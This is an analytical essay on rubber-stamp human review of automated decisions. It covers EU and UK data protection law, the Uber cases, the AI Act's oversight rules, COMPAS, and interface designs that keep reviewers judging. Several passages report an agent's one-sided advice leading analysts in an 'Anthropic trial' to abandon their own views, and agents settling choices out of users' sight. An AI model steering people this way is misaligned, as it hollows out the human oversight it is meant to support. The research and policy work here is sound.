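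The two courts differed mainly over how much Uber had to prove. The district court accepted Uber's description of a human step in its procedure, while the appeal court required Uber to show that the step was more than a formality. The appeal court's approach is much better at catching reviewers who accept everything, since a company that never gave its staff the means to judge will struggle to produce evidence that they used judgement. But a company can learn to produce that evidence. It could give reviewers certificates and have them write two sentences about each driver, even if the reviewers had already decided to follow the software.

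A larger case against Uber concerned decisions that no human reviewed. *Automated decisions* (2026), an announcement from the French regulator CNIL, reports that CNIL's Dutch counterpart fined Uber €824,990,000 in August 2026 after a complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" when Uber temporarily blocked drivers for suspected fraud, and when it blocked them temporarily or permanently for low customer ratings. Uber is appealing and says that people are now involved in these decisions, according to *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp* (Hennis, 2026), an article from a training firm. If a complaint arises about the new process, the authority will face the harder question of whether those people exercise any judgement.

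Hennis suggests that employers check whether their reviewers have the authority to reach a different outcome, can see why the software flagged a particular person, and have the time and standing to disagree. These requirements are sensible, but Hennis also wants reviewers to use their authority often enough to prove that it is real. A reviewer could meet that standard by rejecting a few recommendations at random.

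Hennis stresses that Article 22 applies to whoever decides about the person, so an employer can't pass the duty to its software supplier by contract. After SCHUFA, the supplier may have a duty as well.

### Is Article 22 changing?

Article 22 still has its original wording, but the EU is negotiating a revision. The revision is part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws that the European Commission proposed in November 2025. The package consists of two proposals, and the one on data protection has moved much more slowly than the one on AI (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*).

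The Commission wanted to rewrite Article 22 as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. It also wanted to settle an old dispute over when automating a decision is "necessary" for a contract. One can argue that automating a loan assessment isn't necessary if a person could have done it. The Commission's wording would let a company automate the decision even then.

The changes have met some resistance. SCL's *EDPB and EDPS issue opinion on Digital Omnibus* reports that the EU's data protection authorities asked for clarification of the rules on automated decisions. The *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights organisations, welcomed an early compromise among national governments that appeared to abandon the restructuring. A later draft from the Council of the EU (2026), where those governments negotiate, again described Article 22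 as a right, but an explanatory passage in it said that a company may automate a decision even if a human could also take it.

The Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026) that member governments had agreed their position on 21 October. White reported the next day in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the European Parliament still had to agree its own position before the two could negotiate.

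The May draft kept the word "solely" and didn't say how much a person must do for a decision to fall outside Article 22. The change on contracts could still reduce sham review, because a lender that can lawfully automate its decisions has less reason to employ someone to approve them with a click. The lender would then have to let applicants contest the results.

### Britain's new test

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU and has since replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, in force since 5 February 2026. Article 22A defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. Ministers can make regulations under Article 22D about what counts as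 meaningful.

Failing the test also has different consequences now, because organisations may take most significant decisions by software alone. Article 22B keeps tighter limits for sensitive information, such as data about health or ethnicity. For other decisions, Article 22C's safeguards require organisations to tell people about the decision and enable them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

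The hiring manager who glanced at the applicants marked red before rejecting them wouldn't pass the test of meaningful involvement. A manager who read each of those applications and deferred to the score probably would, as in the EU.

Meaningful human involvement in a decision can leave the person affected worse off. If Dana's housing association is in England, she could argue that the manager who approved 400 cases wasn't meaningfully involved. The association would then owe her the Article 22C safeguards, which she could use to explain that the council was late with her rent. If the manager had instead spent ten minutes on her file, found no mention of the delay, and approved the case, Dana would have received more human judgement but lost her right under Article 22C to supply the one fact that mattered. She might have other ways to object, such as defending the claim in court, but by then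 the association would already have sued her.

The safeguards aren't complete protection either, because the employee who handles Dana's objection may also defer to the software. But that employee would at least have something new to consider, and would have to ignore it to give the same answer.

### What did the official know about the system?

*The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) starts from a gap in Article 22C, whose safeguards don't apply once a person is meaningfully involved in a decision, even if AI materially influenced it. Huq argues that when the decision-maker is a public authority, an older rule, the *Tameside* duty to inquire, covers such cases.

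In 1976, voters in Tameside, near Manchester, elected a council that wanted to keep the area's grammar schools, which the previous council had agreed to replace with comprehensives. The new council had little time to select pupils, and teachers were threatening not to cooperate. The education secretary thought the plan unreasonable and ordered the council to go ahead with comprehensives. The House of Lords, then the highest court, ruled against him.

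Huq explains that Lord Diplock, one of the judges, asked whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it. The minister had to decide whether it was unreasonable for the council to proceed, not whether its selection procedure was satisfactory. He knew about the teachers' threat, but hadn't found out whether the council could manage without them.

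On Huq's argument, an official who relies on AI may need to inquire into the system as well as the case. The more officials rely on a recommendation, the more they need to know whether the system is suitable and reliable. The benefits officer whose software labels claimants "non-compliant" has to decide whether they had a good reason for missing their appointments. If she looks only at the label, she has asked the wrong question. If she doesn't know that the software ignores reasons, she also lacks information she needs to make that decision.

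This is almost the opposite of the criminal courts' presumption that a computer was working properly. It also covers something the data protection tests largely miss, since an officer can read a whole file carefully without knowing how often the software is wrong. Browne Jacobson's *AI in local decision making*, written by a law firm for councils, warns of similar trouble for an authority that can't explain the source or quality of its key inputs.

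The difficulty is how much inquiry a court will require. Huq cites a 2014 case about the reburial of Richard III, in which the court held that authorities mainly decide for themselves what to investigate. Even if more inquiry would have been sensible, a court will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had the information it needed. In a 2019 immigration case, the Court of Appeal added that having the relevant information matters more when an official has wide discretion.

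The legal scholar Paul Craig doubts that this standard is demanding enough for AI, and suggests closer scrutiny where a system threatens fundamental rights or other important interests. Huq replies that the existing standard can adapt, because when an official relies heavily on a system, information about its reliability may be so central that deciding without it is irrational. This seems right for an authority that asked nothing about reliability. It is less reassuring if the authority accepted a supplier's claim of 95% accuracy without asking about claimants with sick children, because a judge could find that disappointing but not irrational.

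An official who accepts everything the software recommends could also pass the *Tameside* test. If her department had tested the software thoroughly and had good evidence that it suited these cases, a court might find that the authority had informed itself properly. English law separately bars officials with discretion from applying a policy so rigidly that they refuse to consider exceptions. She could break that rule by never listening to claimants, but someone would have to prove it.

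These duties bind public bodies, so they don't help someone a private employer has rejected. The public sector may eventually get more specific rules. Local Government Lawyer, a British legal news site, reports that the Law Commission, which recommends reforms to Parliament, has chosen automated decision-making in the public sector as one of its new projects. The project description covers decisions "using" algorithms, so it isn't limited to decisions that software takes alone.

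### The EU AI Act and automation bias

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of "high-risk" AI systems, including many used in hiring and credit scoring, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of the possibility of automation bias.

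The EU AI Act is one of the few laws to name a psychological bias, automation bias, which is an advance on assuming that anyone with authority will use it. But Article 14 concerns what overseers are *able* to do. A reviewer could understand the system perfectly, complete a course on automation bias and still approve every recommendation, and the company that built the system would have complied. Article 26 adds that the organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. That gives a regulator a reason to object if reviewers have only 18 seconds per case, though the Act sets no minimum time.

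Article 14 comes closest to requiring an act of judgement when a system identifies people remotely, for instance by matching faces from a camera against a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Even this requirement can't prevent both people from trusting the match over their own judgement.

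Barot points out that the Act is concerned with excessive trust, whereas the research has found both excessive trust and distrust. In a psychiatric study by Jacobs and colleagues (2021), clinicians who knew such systems well were less likely to follow a recommendation, whether or not it was right. Training that made reviewers more sceptical in this way might help an organisation show that its staff weren't automatically approving recommendations, without improving their decisions.

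Article 14 is not yet in effect. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in July through the Digital Omnibus regulation on AI. Rijo gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI covered by product safety law.

### Risk scores in Wisconsin

American courts have mostly dealt with these tools under constitutional rules about fair procedure. The best-known case is *State v. Loomis*, which the Supreme Court of Wisconsin decided in 2016. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to two charges connected with a drive-by shooting and received a six-year prison sentence. The judge had seen a report from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending, which rated Loomis as high-risk. Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge the score's accuracy because the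 company kept its calculation secret, and that a prediction based on data about groups denied him an individual sentence.

The court upheld the sentence but limited how judges may use the scores. Judges can't use a score to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and they must explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Reports containing scores must warn judges, among other things, that the calculation is secret, that the scores describe groups, and that some studies had raised concerns about bias against minorities.

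A judge who always follows COMPAS could comply with all of this. Nearly every serious case contains facts that would support a long sentence, so the judge could follow the score and then list those facts as reasons. The trial judge in *Loomis* mentioned the score when ruling out probation, and later said the sentence would have been the same without it. That may well have been true, but the analysts in the Anthropic trial also gave reasons for choices that a coin toss had largely determined, so a list of reasons other than the score is weak evidence of independent judgement.

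The requirement still does some good, because an appeal court can examine the reasons and a defendant can attack them even if he can't inspect the program. In Europe, a person in Loomis's position would have a stronger claim to an explanation of the score itself. France goes further. Its data protection law, Barot notes, excludes judicial decisions based on automated processing.

### Green's case against human oversight rules

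Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, thinks most rules of this kind are misguided. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 policies from different countries. Some restricted decisions based solely on automation, some insisted that officials keep their discretion, and others required human input to be meaningful. Green's argument has two main steps:

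1. The policies assume that people can spot a system's errors and override them appropriately. The evidence suggests that people generally can't do this well.
2. Because of that assumption, governments can adopt flawed systems by promising that a person will have the last word. If something goes wrong, the officials who chose the system can blame whoever was supposed to oversee it.

Barot's review gives evidence for the first step. In the psychiatric study, clinicians chose treatments for fictitious patients, some with a system's recommendations and brief explanations, and some without. The recommendations barely changed overall performance, and both groups did worse than the system alone. When the system was wrong, clinicians who saw its recommendation did worse than those who didn't. Barot also describes a 2019 experiment by Green and a colleague that imitated COMPAS. People who saw the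 algorithm's risk estimates made worse predictions than the algorithm, couldn't judge how well they or the algorithm had done, and amplified its bias against some groups.

The review also suggests that the law can add to the problem, because fear of blame and very short deadlines both push people towards accepting recommendations. A statute that makes a named person responsible for the final decision without addressing workload or blame could therefore encourage the deference it was meant to prevent.

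Some of the evidence Barot reviews doesn't support Green. In another study, Gaube and colleagues (2021) gave doctors advice labelled as coming from either an AI or a human. Bad advice made their diagnoses worse under either label. Barot suggests that the doctors may have been influenced simply because they saw the advice before forming their own view. If so, reviewers might do better if they judged the case before seeing the advice, and their failures so far don't show that human oversight can't work.

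Green proposes that governments justify a system before they use it. An agency would have to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision, and give evidence that any human oversight it plans will work. It could go ahead only after the public or its representatives had reviewed and approved that justification.

### In defence of human review

Catching errors is only one reason to require a human. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price write that a person may also be there to justify a decision, treat someone with dignity, slow a process down, keep it going when the software fails, or carry legal responsibility. They agree with Green that lawmakers often add a human without thinking about what that human can do. They want lawmakers to decide which role they need filled and then regulate the whole arrangement, including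 the working conditions, so that someone can perform it.

This answers part of Green's criticism. An official who is no better than the software at predicting missed appointments may still be able to hear that a claimant's child was ill. People can also enforce the right to a human reviewer. The Amsterdam drivers could challenge their own deactivations because the law required more than symbolic human involvement. A public hearing about Uber's software, held before they had driven for the company, would have helped them much less.

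But Green's second step still holds, because some of these roles can make matters worse. A human whose job is to carry legal responsibility can easily become a moral crumple zone. A promise of dignity means little if the official has 18 seconds for each person.

Green's proposal handles reviewers who accept everything better than the existing rules do. The agency would have to test its reviewers on cases where the software was wrong, and if they approved those too, it couldn't claim that oversight worked. This is also fairer than waiting for an individual to prove afterwards that nobody read their file. However, reviewers who do well in a trial may become complacent after a year of mostly correct recommendations, so one approval at the start wouldn't be enough.

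Public approval can also go wrong. Ministers approved Robodebt, which was unlawful from the start. Green would reply that they approved it without public evidence that averaging produced correct debts, and that the proposal would require such evidence. That is a good reply, but it depends on outside reviewers being willing to look for evidence the agency hasn't offered.

The two approaches are compatible. If the housing association had been required to justify its program in advance, somebody might have discovered that the program couldn't distinguish late benefits from unpaid rent. If nobody had, Dana would still have needed a person to report the mistake to.

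## Which designs and working conditions keep the person the author?

A law can require an employer to involve a person in a decision, but whether that person judges anything depends largely on the software and the working conditions. Researchers have proposed many remedies, each of which helps with only some of the four conditions of authorship: *standards* that someone has chosen or adopted, *insight* into them, *exercise* of judgement on the case, and *effect* on the result. For example, clear criteria don't help a manager who has 18 seconds per case, and even two free weeks wouldn't let her question criteria that she can't see.

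### The values in the tool

Zeiser suggests three strategies for keeping a decision attributable to the person who makes it. In one, *endorsement*, users can see the value judgements in a tool and approve or reject them. To do this, Susan would need a general account of what her ranking tool rewards before she starts using it, and a more specific account of each recommendation.

Existing methods can give Susan part of this. A *counterfactual explanation* shows what change in the input would have changed the output, for instance that a candidate with one more year of experience would have made the shortlist. But she still has to judge whether a year of experience should matter that much. Zeiser cites a similar warning about heat maps, which mark the parts of an image that most influenced a result. A doctor also needs to know whether it was reasonable for those parts to influence the result,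 and the map doesn't show that. Zeiser therefore prefers, where possible, systems whose workings people can understand from the outset.

Endorsement serves standards and insight, but a recruiter who sees the weights and disagrees with them can only ignore the tool. *Adjustment* lets her change them. Suppose the tool scores candidates out of 10 for specialist skill and for teamwork. The brilliant specialist gets 9 and 5, and the person who would hold the team together gets 6 and 9. If skill counts for a share *w* of the total, then

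specialist's score = 9*w* + 5(1 − *w*) = 5 + 4*w*

team-builder's score = 6*w* + 9(1 − *w*) = 9 − 3*w*

The specialist comes first when *w* is greater than 4/7, or about 57%. If the tool displayed that figure, Susan would learn that the ranking depends on whether skill matters noticeably more than teamwork in this job, which she could decide herself. She shouldn't take the 57% too seriously because, as Kozlovski argued, the two qualities may not belong on one scale.

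Zeiser uses Gal's classification of assistants, which range from those that carry out users' stated preferences, to those that let users select from menus, to those that predict preferences from users' data. Stating or selecting preferences best preserves the user's authorship. If a tool inferred Susan's weights from her past choices, she might again not know what they were.

Letting recruiters adjust an algorithm's weights can also make decisions less fair. If each recruiter sets her own weights, the same application can succeed with one and fail with another, and a recruiter who favours an applicant can change the weights until that applicant wins. A company can reduce both problems by agreeing on the weights before any applications arrive.

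Zeiser's remaining strategy is to leave value judgements out of the tool. Susan's software could list each candidate's qualifications, languages and years of experience without recommending anyone. She would then have to weigh and compare the candidates herself, which makes this the slowest strategy. Somebody would still have decided what counts as relevant experience, just as somebody sets the threshold at which a mole gets a label.

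Zeiser argues for these strategies on philosophical grounds and doesn't test them. The strategies give people the means to judge, but someone who sees a recommendation before forming an opinion may never use those means.

### Judging before seeing the advice

Doctors and pilots have long used checklists, "diagnostic time-outs" and rules such as considering an alternative diagnosis before accepting the obvious one. Researchers call these *cognitive forcing functions* because they interrupt a quick, habitual response and make people think. In decision support, a common version withholds the recommendation until the user has recorded their own view.

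Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested cognitive forcing with AI advice in 2021. According to the summary in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), forcing reduced overreliance more than ordinary explanations did, but people often found the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome.

Later results are mixed. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), forcing reduces automation bias more reliably than explanations do in single decisions. But it cites an experiment with 373 participants on the risk of violence in psychiatric cases, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations. They failed particularly with people low in *need for cognition*, the tendency to enjoy effortful thinking, so forcing may be least effective for the people who need it most.

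Recording a view helps meet the exercise condition, because a person usually has to consider a case to form one. But the view may not affect the result. In the Anthropic trial, when the agent disagreed with a side analysts had taken, they often abandoned it.

The view a person forms before seeing the software's recommendation is useful to the employer even if she later abandons it. It is independent evidence of where the software may be wrong, and it lets the employer calculate the weight of advice, which measures how far she moved towards the recommendation. Some caseworkers in Allegheny County were tempted to adjust their estimates to match the software's. If they had recorded their estimates before seeing the software's, they would have had no number to match.

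Judging first takes time. If Susan spends four minutes on each of 300 applications before she sees the ranking, she needs 20 hours, and the ranking saves her almost no time. Judging first can also make decisions less accurate, because people who have committed to a view may defend it against better advice. It therefore suits decisions in which the person knows or values something that the software leaves out. An employer can save time by requiring this only for borderline cases and a random sample of the others.

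### Showing the alternatives

The computer scientist Tim Miller proposes *evaluative AI*, which gives evidence for and against each option instead of a recommendation. In Dana's case, a housing officer would see that the account is ten weeks in arrears, which is a reason to go to court, and that the council pays the rent, which is a reason to phone the council first. With no recommendation to accept, the officer would have to compare the options.

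*Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026), a study of clinicians making critical-care decisions, gives the idea some support. The clinicians reasoned most deeply when they had several plausible plans in mind and used the AI to distinguish between them. But one clinician compared the predicted outcomes of giving a patient diuretics and of doing nothing, and thought the AI was "suggesting" diuretics. Others found it reassuring that some treatment options had no significant effect on mortality, because they could then do what they usually did. People can evidently treat a comparison as a recommendation, and they may fall back on habit when the comparison is inconclusive.

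AI agents make alternatives harder to see because they settle many choices before anyone looks at the result. *Agentic Path Maps* (2026) tested a display of the analyses an agent could have done but didn't. The 48 participants rarely considered alternatives on their own, but relied less on the agent when the display showed some. Pipeline Mag's *Showing Users an Agent's Hidden Decisions Costs Effort* (2026) reports that deference to an extreme result fell by a standardised 0.63, a moderate effect, and review took about 138 seconds longer. Showing nine alternatives had no clear benefit over showing three. Experts had prepared the alternatives, so it is unclear whether an agent could supply equally good ones.

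Pipeline Mag also describes Sidecar, a prototype from Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto. It displays a "decision card" whenever the agent settles something the user didn't specify, such as how many dishes a party of a given size needs. With Sidecar, 16 participants spent less of their waiting time on other things (13%, down from 35%) and felt they considered more alternatives. Their median rating of mental demand rose from 2.5 to 5. Five mentioned the novelty of the cards, so the effect might fade with use.

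According to 凤凰网, the researchers behind the Anthropic trial proposed that an agent could present the strongest arguments for both sides, or ask where the user stands before giving an opinion. Presenting both sides would address the one-sided advice that the researchers blamed for the agent's influence. Asking first is a form of cognitive forcing and has the same limits.

Turner thinks a user can already get something similar by giving an agent standing instructions to make its choices explicit and explain why a competent analyst might choose differently. This takes little effort, but the user has to think of it.

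For long tasks, Anthropic has added a Plan Mode to Claude Code, which lets the user edit and approve the agent's whole plan before anything happens. The company found that users sometimes tune out repeated requests to approve single steps. Before the analysis runs, an analyst could notice that the plan counts every farm equally. *AI Watchdog* cites a study in which breaking a data analysis into editable subgoals and assumptions helped people check and steer it. But a plan that lists only the agent's chosen options is still one-sided advice. Neither Sidecar nor the path maps have been compared directly with asking users beforehand, which might take less time than reviewing afterwards.

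### Questions and warnings

Jovchevski and colleagues recommend adding *epistemic friction*, meaning features that make people stop and think before they act on an output. A *reflection machine* does this with questions. For a doctor, these might be why the software reached its diagnosis, what else could explain the symptoms, or whether anything about this patient is unusual.

A *defeater* gives the user a reason to doubt the output. An *undercutting* defeater is a reason to think the output is unreliable, such as a notice that the scan is blurred. A *rebutting* defeater is evidence against the conclusion. If the software diagnoses condition A, the screen might also show laboratory results more typical of condition B.

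Reflection machines mainly support exercise, while defeaters support both insight and exercise. Both take too long to use in decisions made in seconds. Jovchevski and colleagues argue for them mostly from theory, so it is not yet clear how much either would reduce uncritical acceptance at work.

A reflection machine could have biases. Jovchevski and colleagues think this is less serious than bias in a recommendation, because a question isn't a fact that someone can simply accept. That seems only partly right. If a housing officer is always shown a question about the cost of unpaid rent, and never one about why the tenant is in arrears, the questions steer her without asserting anything. Choosing them requires a value judgement, and someone should be responsible for it.

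Routine is probably a bigger danger. By the fiftieth case, an officer can type "yes, considered" as automatically as she clicks "approve". Jovchevski and colleagues accept this, and suggest that a language model could ask follow-up questions based on what she writes. They warn that over time the user and the model may adapt to each other until the questions are no longer challenging.

Defeaters can fail because most warnings are unnecessary. The housing software makes 10,000 recommendations in two years, of which 400 are wrong. If a defeater appears with 60% of the wrong recommendations and 10% of the right ones, it appears 240 + 960 = 1,200 times. A manager who checked all the flagged cases could catch 240 errors by reading 12% of the files, which would be well worth her time. But she would find nothing wrong in four out of five of them, and she might well stop checking.

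Someone also has to anticipate the problem. If the data team had known that late housing benefit looks like unpaid rent, it could have written a warning for accounts like Dana's, though fixing the program would have been better.

### Do explanations help people judge?

Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) argue in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* that in many cases a person can't bear responsibility for a decision without access to the reasons behind the software's recommendation. Their example is Herbert, the HR executive who rejected April. In a longer version of the story, Herbert reads the applications himself and puts April in his top three. She has relevant experience and great grades from Yale, speaks a useful foreign language and has worked abroad. The software leaves her out of its top three.

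The software's recommendation may reflect a bias against Black women, or the software may have detected that people with the candidate's combination of strengths soon leave for better jobs. Herbert can't tell which, so he can't weigh the reasons for the recommendation against his own, and his decision will be arbitrary whether or not he follows it. Baum and colleagues conclude that an unexplained recommendation is pointless when he agrees with it, and undermines his responsibility when he disagrees and his own reasons aren't conclusive.

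Both parts of this conclusion are a little too strong. If the software reached the same result independently, Herbert has reason to be more confident. And following it isn't arbitrary if it has a better record than his on cases like this one, as Baum and colleagues concede. But employers can rarely measure that record, because they never find out how the rejected applicants would have performed.

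Baum and colleagues want explanations to name the information that actually contributed to the output, rather than offer a plausible story composed afterwards. Such an explanation can help even when the software doesn't use race directly. If the explanation shows that an applicant's university, hobbies and postcode counted heavily, Herbert may notice that together these details indicate her race.

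An experiment with written rationales gives reason for caution. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, reports the experiment, and Okoone, a consultancy, gives further details. In total, 228 evaluators screened nearly 50 entries to an MIT innovation challenge. Some worked alone, some saw a language model's recommendation to pass or reject each entry, and some saw the recommendation with a written rationale.

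The evaluators who worked alone made the same decision as the model 54% of the time. Those who saw its recommendation agreed with it about 75% of the time overall, whether or not they also saw the rationale. The recommendation alone therefore removed nearly half of the disagreements (21 of 46 percentage points).

Lane and colleagues found that both groups with AI made better decisions than the unaided group, but the rationale didn't improve quality further. Okoone, however, reports that the rationale cancelled the improvement. The rationale did make evaluators more willing to follow a recommendation to *reject*, and they rejected more entries that a panel of four experts considered worth advancing. Lane and colleagues attribute this compliance to how persuasive and consistent the text was.

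These results don't refute Baum and colleagues, because the evaluators were in a different position from Herbert. He had already formed a view and wanted to compare the software's reasons with his own. The evaluators received a fluent argument for one side, perhaps before they had a view. A language model's written rationale also may not describe what produced its recommendation.

*AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than doing the task unaided. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from this research and adds that explanations can also help by making it more worthwhile to check the advice than to trust it.

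Some people avoid explanations even when they are available. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute* describes experiments by the economist Alex Chan in which participants acted as loan officers and decided which of two unemployed borrowers would get a real $10,000 loan. About 80% chose to see the AI's risk scores, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation. Participants who earned more if borrowers repaid were especially likely to avoid explanations that might involve race and gender.

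In another of Chan's experiments, an AI rated a loan as high-risk, possibly because the borrower had a two-year gap in employment. Participants then learned that the borrower had spent the gap earning a professional certificate. The amount they were willing to pay for an explanation of the rating fell by 25.6%, although it should have risen, because an explanation could show whether the gap had caused the rating, which would make the rating misleading. The amount rose, by 23.7%, only when the researchers guided participants through this logic.

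Software can inform a loan officer's judgement by giving a reason she can check, such as "high-risk because of a two-year gap" in employment. She may also have information about the gap that the software lacks. A reason such as "the profile suggests limited long-term alignment" doesn't give her a fact to check.

A rationale informs the reader's judgement when it gives the factors that actually affected the output, when she can test it against the case with reasonable effort, and when she has her own view or an opposing argument to compare it with. Otherwise it tends to replace her judgement. It may then be worse than a recommendation without reasons, because she can repeat the reasons and appear to have judged the case herself.

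### Time, freedom to disagree, and practice

All of these designs take time. If showing alternatives added 138 seconds to each of the housing manager's 400 cases, she would need more than 15 extra hours for a task she has two hours to do. An employer should find out how long a competent person needs to notice that something is wrong, and then limit the number of cases to match. The employer will have to pay for more reviewers or take fewer tenants to court.

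Freedom to disagree with the software helps meet the effect condition. An employer could ask reviewers for a short reason for every decision or for none, rather than only for overrides. Freedom to disagree will allow bad overrides as well as good ones. Removing all options except one, as in the delivery-drone experiment, would prevent bad overrides, but it would leave the person almost nothing to decide.

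What people have to answer for also matters. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a study by Linda Skitka and colleagues (2000) in which people made fewer errors of omission and commission when they were accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. Making them accountable only for a tracking task didn't have this effect. A hospital that wants its doctors to use their own judgment should therefore assess how accurate their decisions are, not how fast they work or how often they agree with the software.

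An employer can test whether reviewers are judging at all by planting *seeded errors*, which are deliberately wrong recommendations. Okoone recommends this, though the advice appears to be its own rather than a finding of the experiment. Suppose the housing association adds ten to the manager's list. If she read every file and recognised 60% of errors, the chance of her missing all ten would be 0.4¹⁰, or about 1 in 10,000. If she opened only a dozen of the 400 files, she would miss all ten about three-quarters of the time, even if she recognised every error she saw. Her approval rate can't show whether she is reading the files, but catching none of the errors in a month would be strong evidence that she isn't.

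The association would have to remove the planted cases before any notices went out. Reviewers might also learn to look for planted cases instead of real problems, and those cases would cover only errors somebody had thought of.

Seeding doesn't work when a decision has no right answer, but an employer could adapt the method of the Anthropic trial and randomise which of two equally strong candidates appears at the top of the screen. If recruiters usually chose whoever was at the top, the employer would know that the recruiters' own views had little influence.

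Regular practice without the tool can maintain the skills that insight depends on. The colonoscopy studies haven't established that AI causes a lasting loss of skill, so it's hard to say how much practice is enough. If the software is better than the doctor, unaided practice on real patients could harm them. Practicing on old cases with known outcomes is safer and also gives the doctor feedback.

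In a November 2026 essay, Nicolai Foss lists three requirements for a human in the loop: expertise, independent judgement and effective authority. These correspond fairly closely to insight, exercise and effect. Meeting the requirements doesn't by itself ensure that anyone has considered the standards.

Heil (2026), in *The Human-in-the-Loop Illusion*, mentions Foss's essay and gives an example from a workshop on Microsoft's Copilot. Copilot gave an answer with outdated sources, and the participants checked that it had sources but not whether they were up to date. Heil says the AI had already framed the answer and the participants checked it "inside that frame". They could have rejected the answer, but their standard for accepting it was too weak.

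### Susan's hiring process, redesigned

Suppose 300 people apply for the job, and Susan has ten hours to decide whom to interview. Her tool currently ranks the applications and recommends a shortlist, from which she chooses.

The redesign starts before the job opens. Susan and the team's manager decide what the job requires, how to treat career breaks, and how much a declared commitment to diversity should count. They set the tool's weights to match and record their reasons. This meets the standards condition and gives Susan much of the insight she lacked. It can't meet the exercise or effect conditions, because nobody has looked at an applicant yet.

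When the applications arrive, the tool sorts them by the agreed weights. For each one, it shows the evidence it found under each criterion and how far the weights would have to change to alter the result. Susan's insight improves again but remains incomplete. For example, the tool may not count caring for a relative as experience, and she won't know this unless she reads an application that mentions it.

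She then reads the tool's top 60 applications and a random 30 of the other 240, mixed together and without scores. At four minutes each, the 90 applications take six hours. She marks the people she would interview before she sees how the tool ranked them. Exercise and effect are now present for these 90 applicants if her marks determine who goes forward.

Nobody judges the other 210 applicants, so their individual rejections have no author, although the company is the author of the rule that excluded them. The company should tell these applicants that nobody judged them and let them ask for a person to read their application. The random 30 are a small audit of the rule. If Susan would interview three of them, the unread pile probably contains about 21 more people she would interview, and she should change the weights or read further.

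The tool only now shows her where it disagrees with her. Suppose it disagrees about 15 applicants and she spends five minutes on each. The tool shows evidence for and against interviewing them, with links to the relevant lines of the application. She may find a qualification she missed, and if she changes her mind for that reason, she is exercising judgement. If she adopts the tool's view in 14 of the 15 cases, her company should check whether the evidence justified the changes or she had stopped defending her own views.

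After the interviews, Susan has to choose between the specialist and the person who would hold the team together. The tool makes no recommendation. She knows the standards, has met both candidates, and can appoint either of them. She writes down her deciding reasons and could explain them to the rejected candidate. Her decision meets all four conditions, even though another good recruiter might have chosen differently.

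The reading and the comparison take seven and a quarter hours, compared with the 20 it would take her to read everything. She can use the time saved to read more of the unread applications. But if the next vacancy attracts 600 people and she still reads only 90 applications, the number of applicants nobody considers will rise from 210 to 510.
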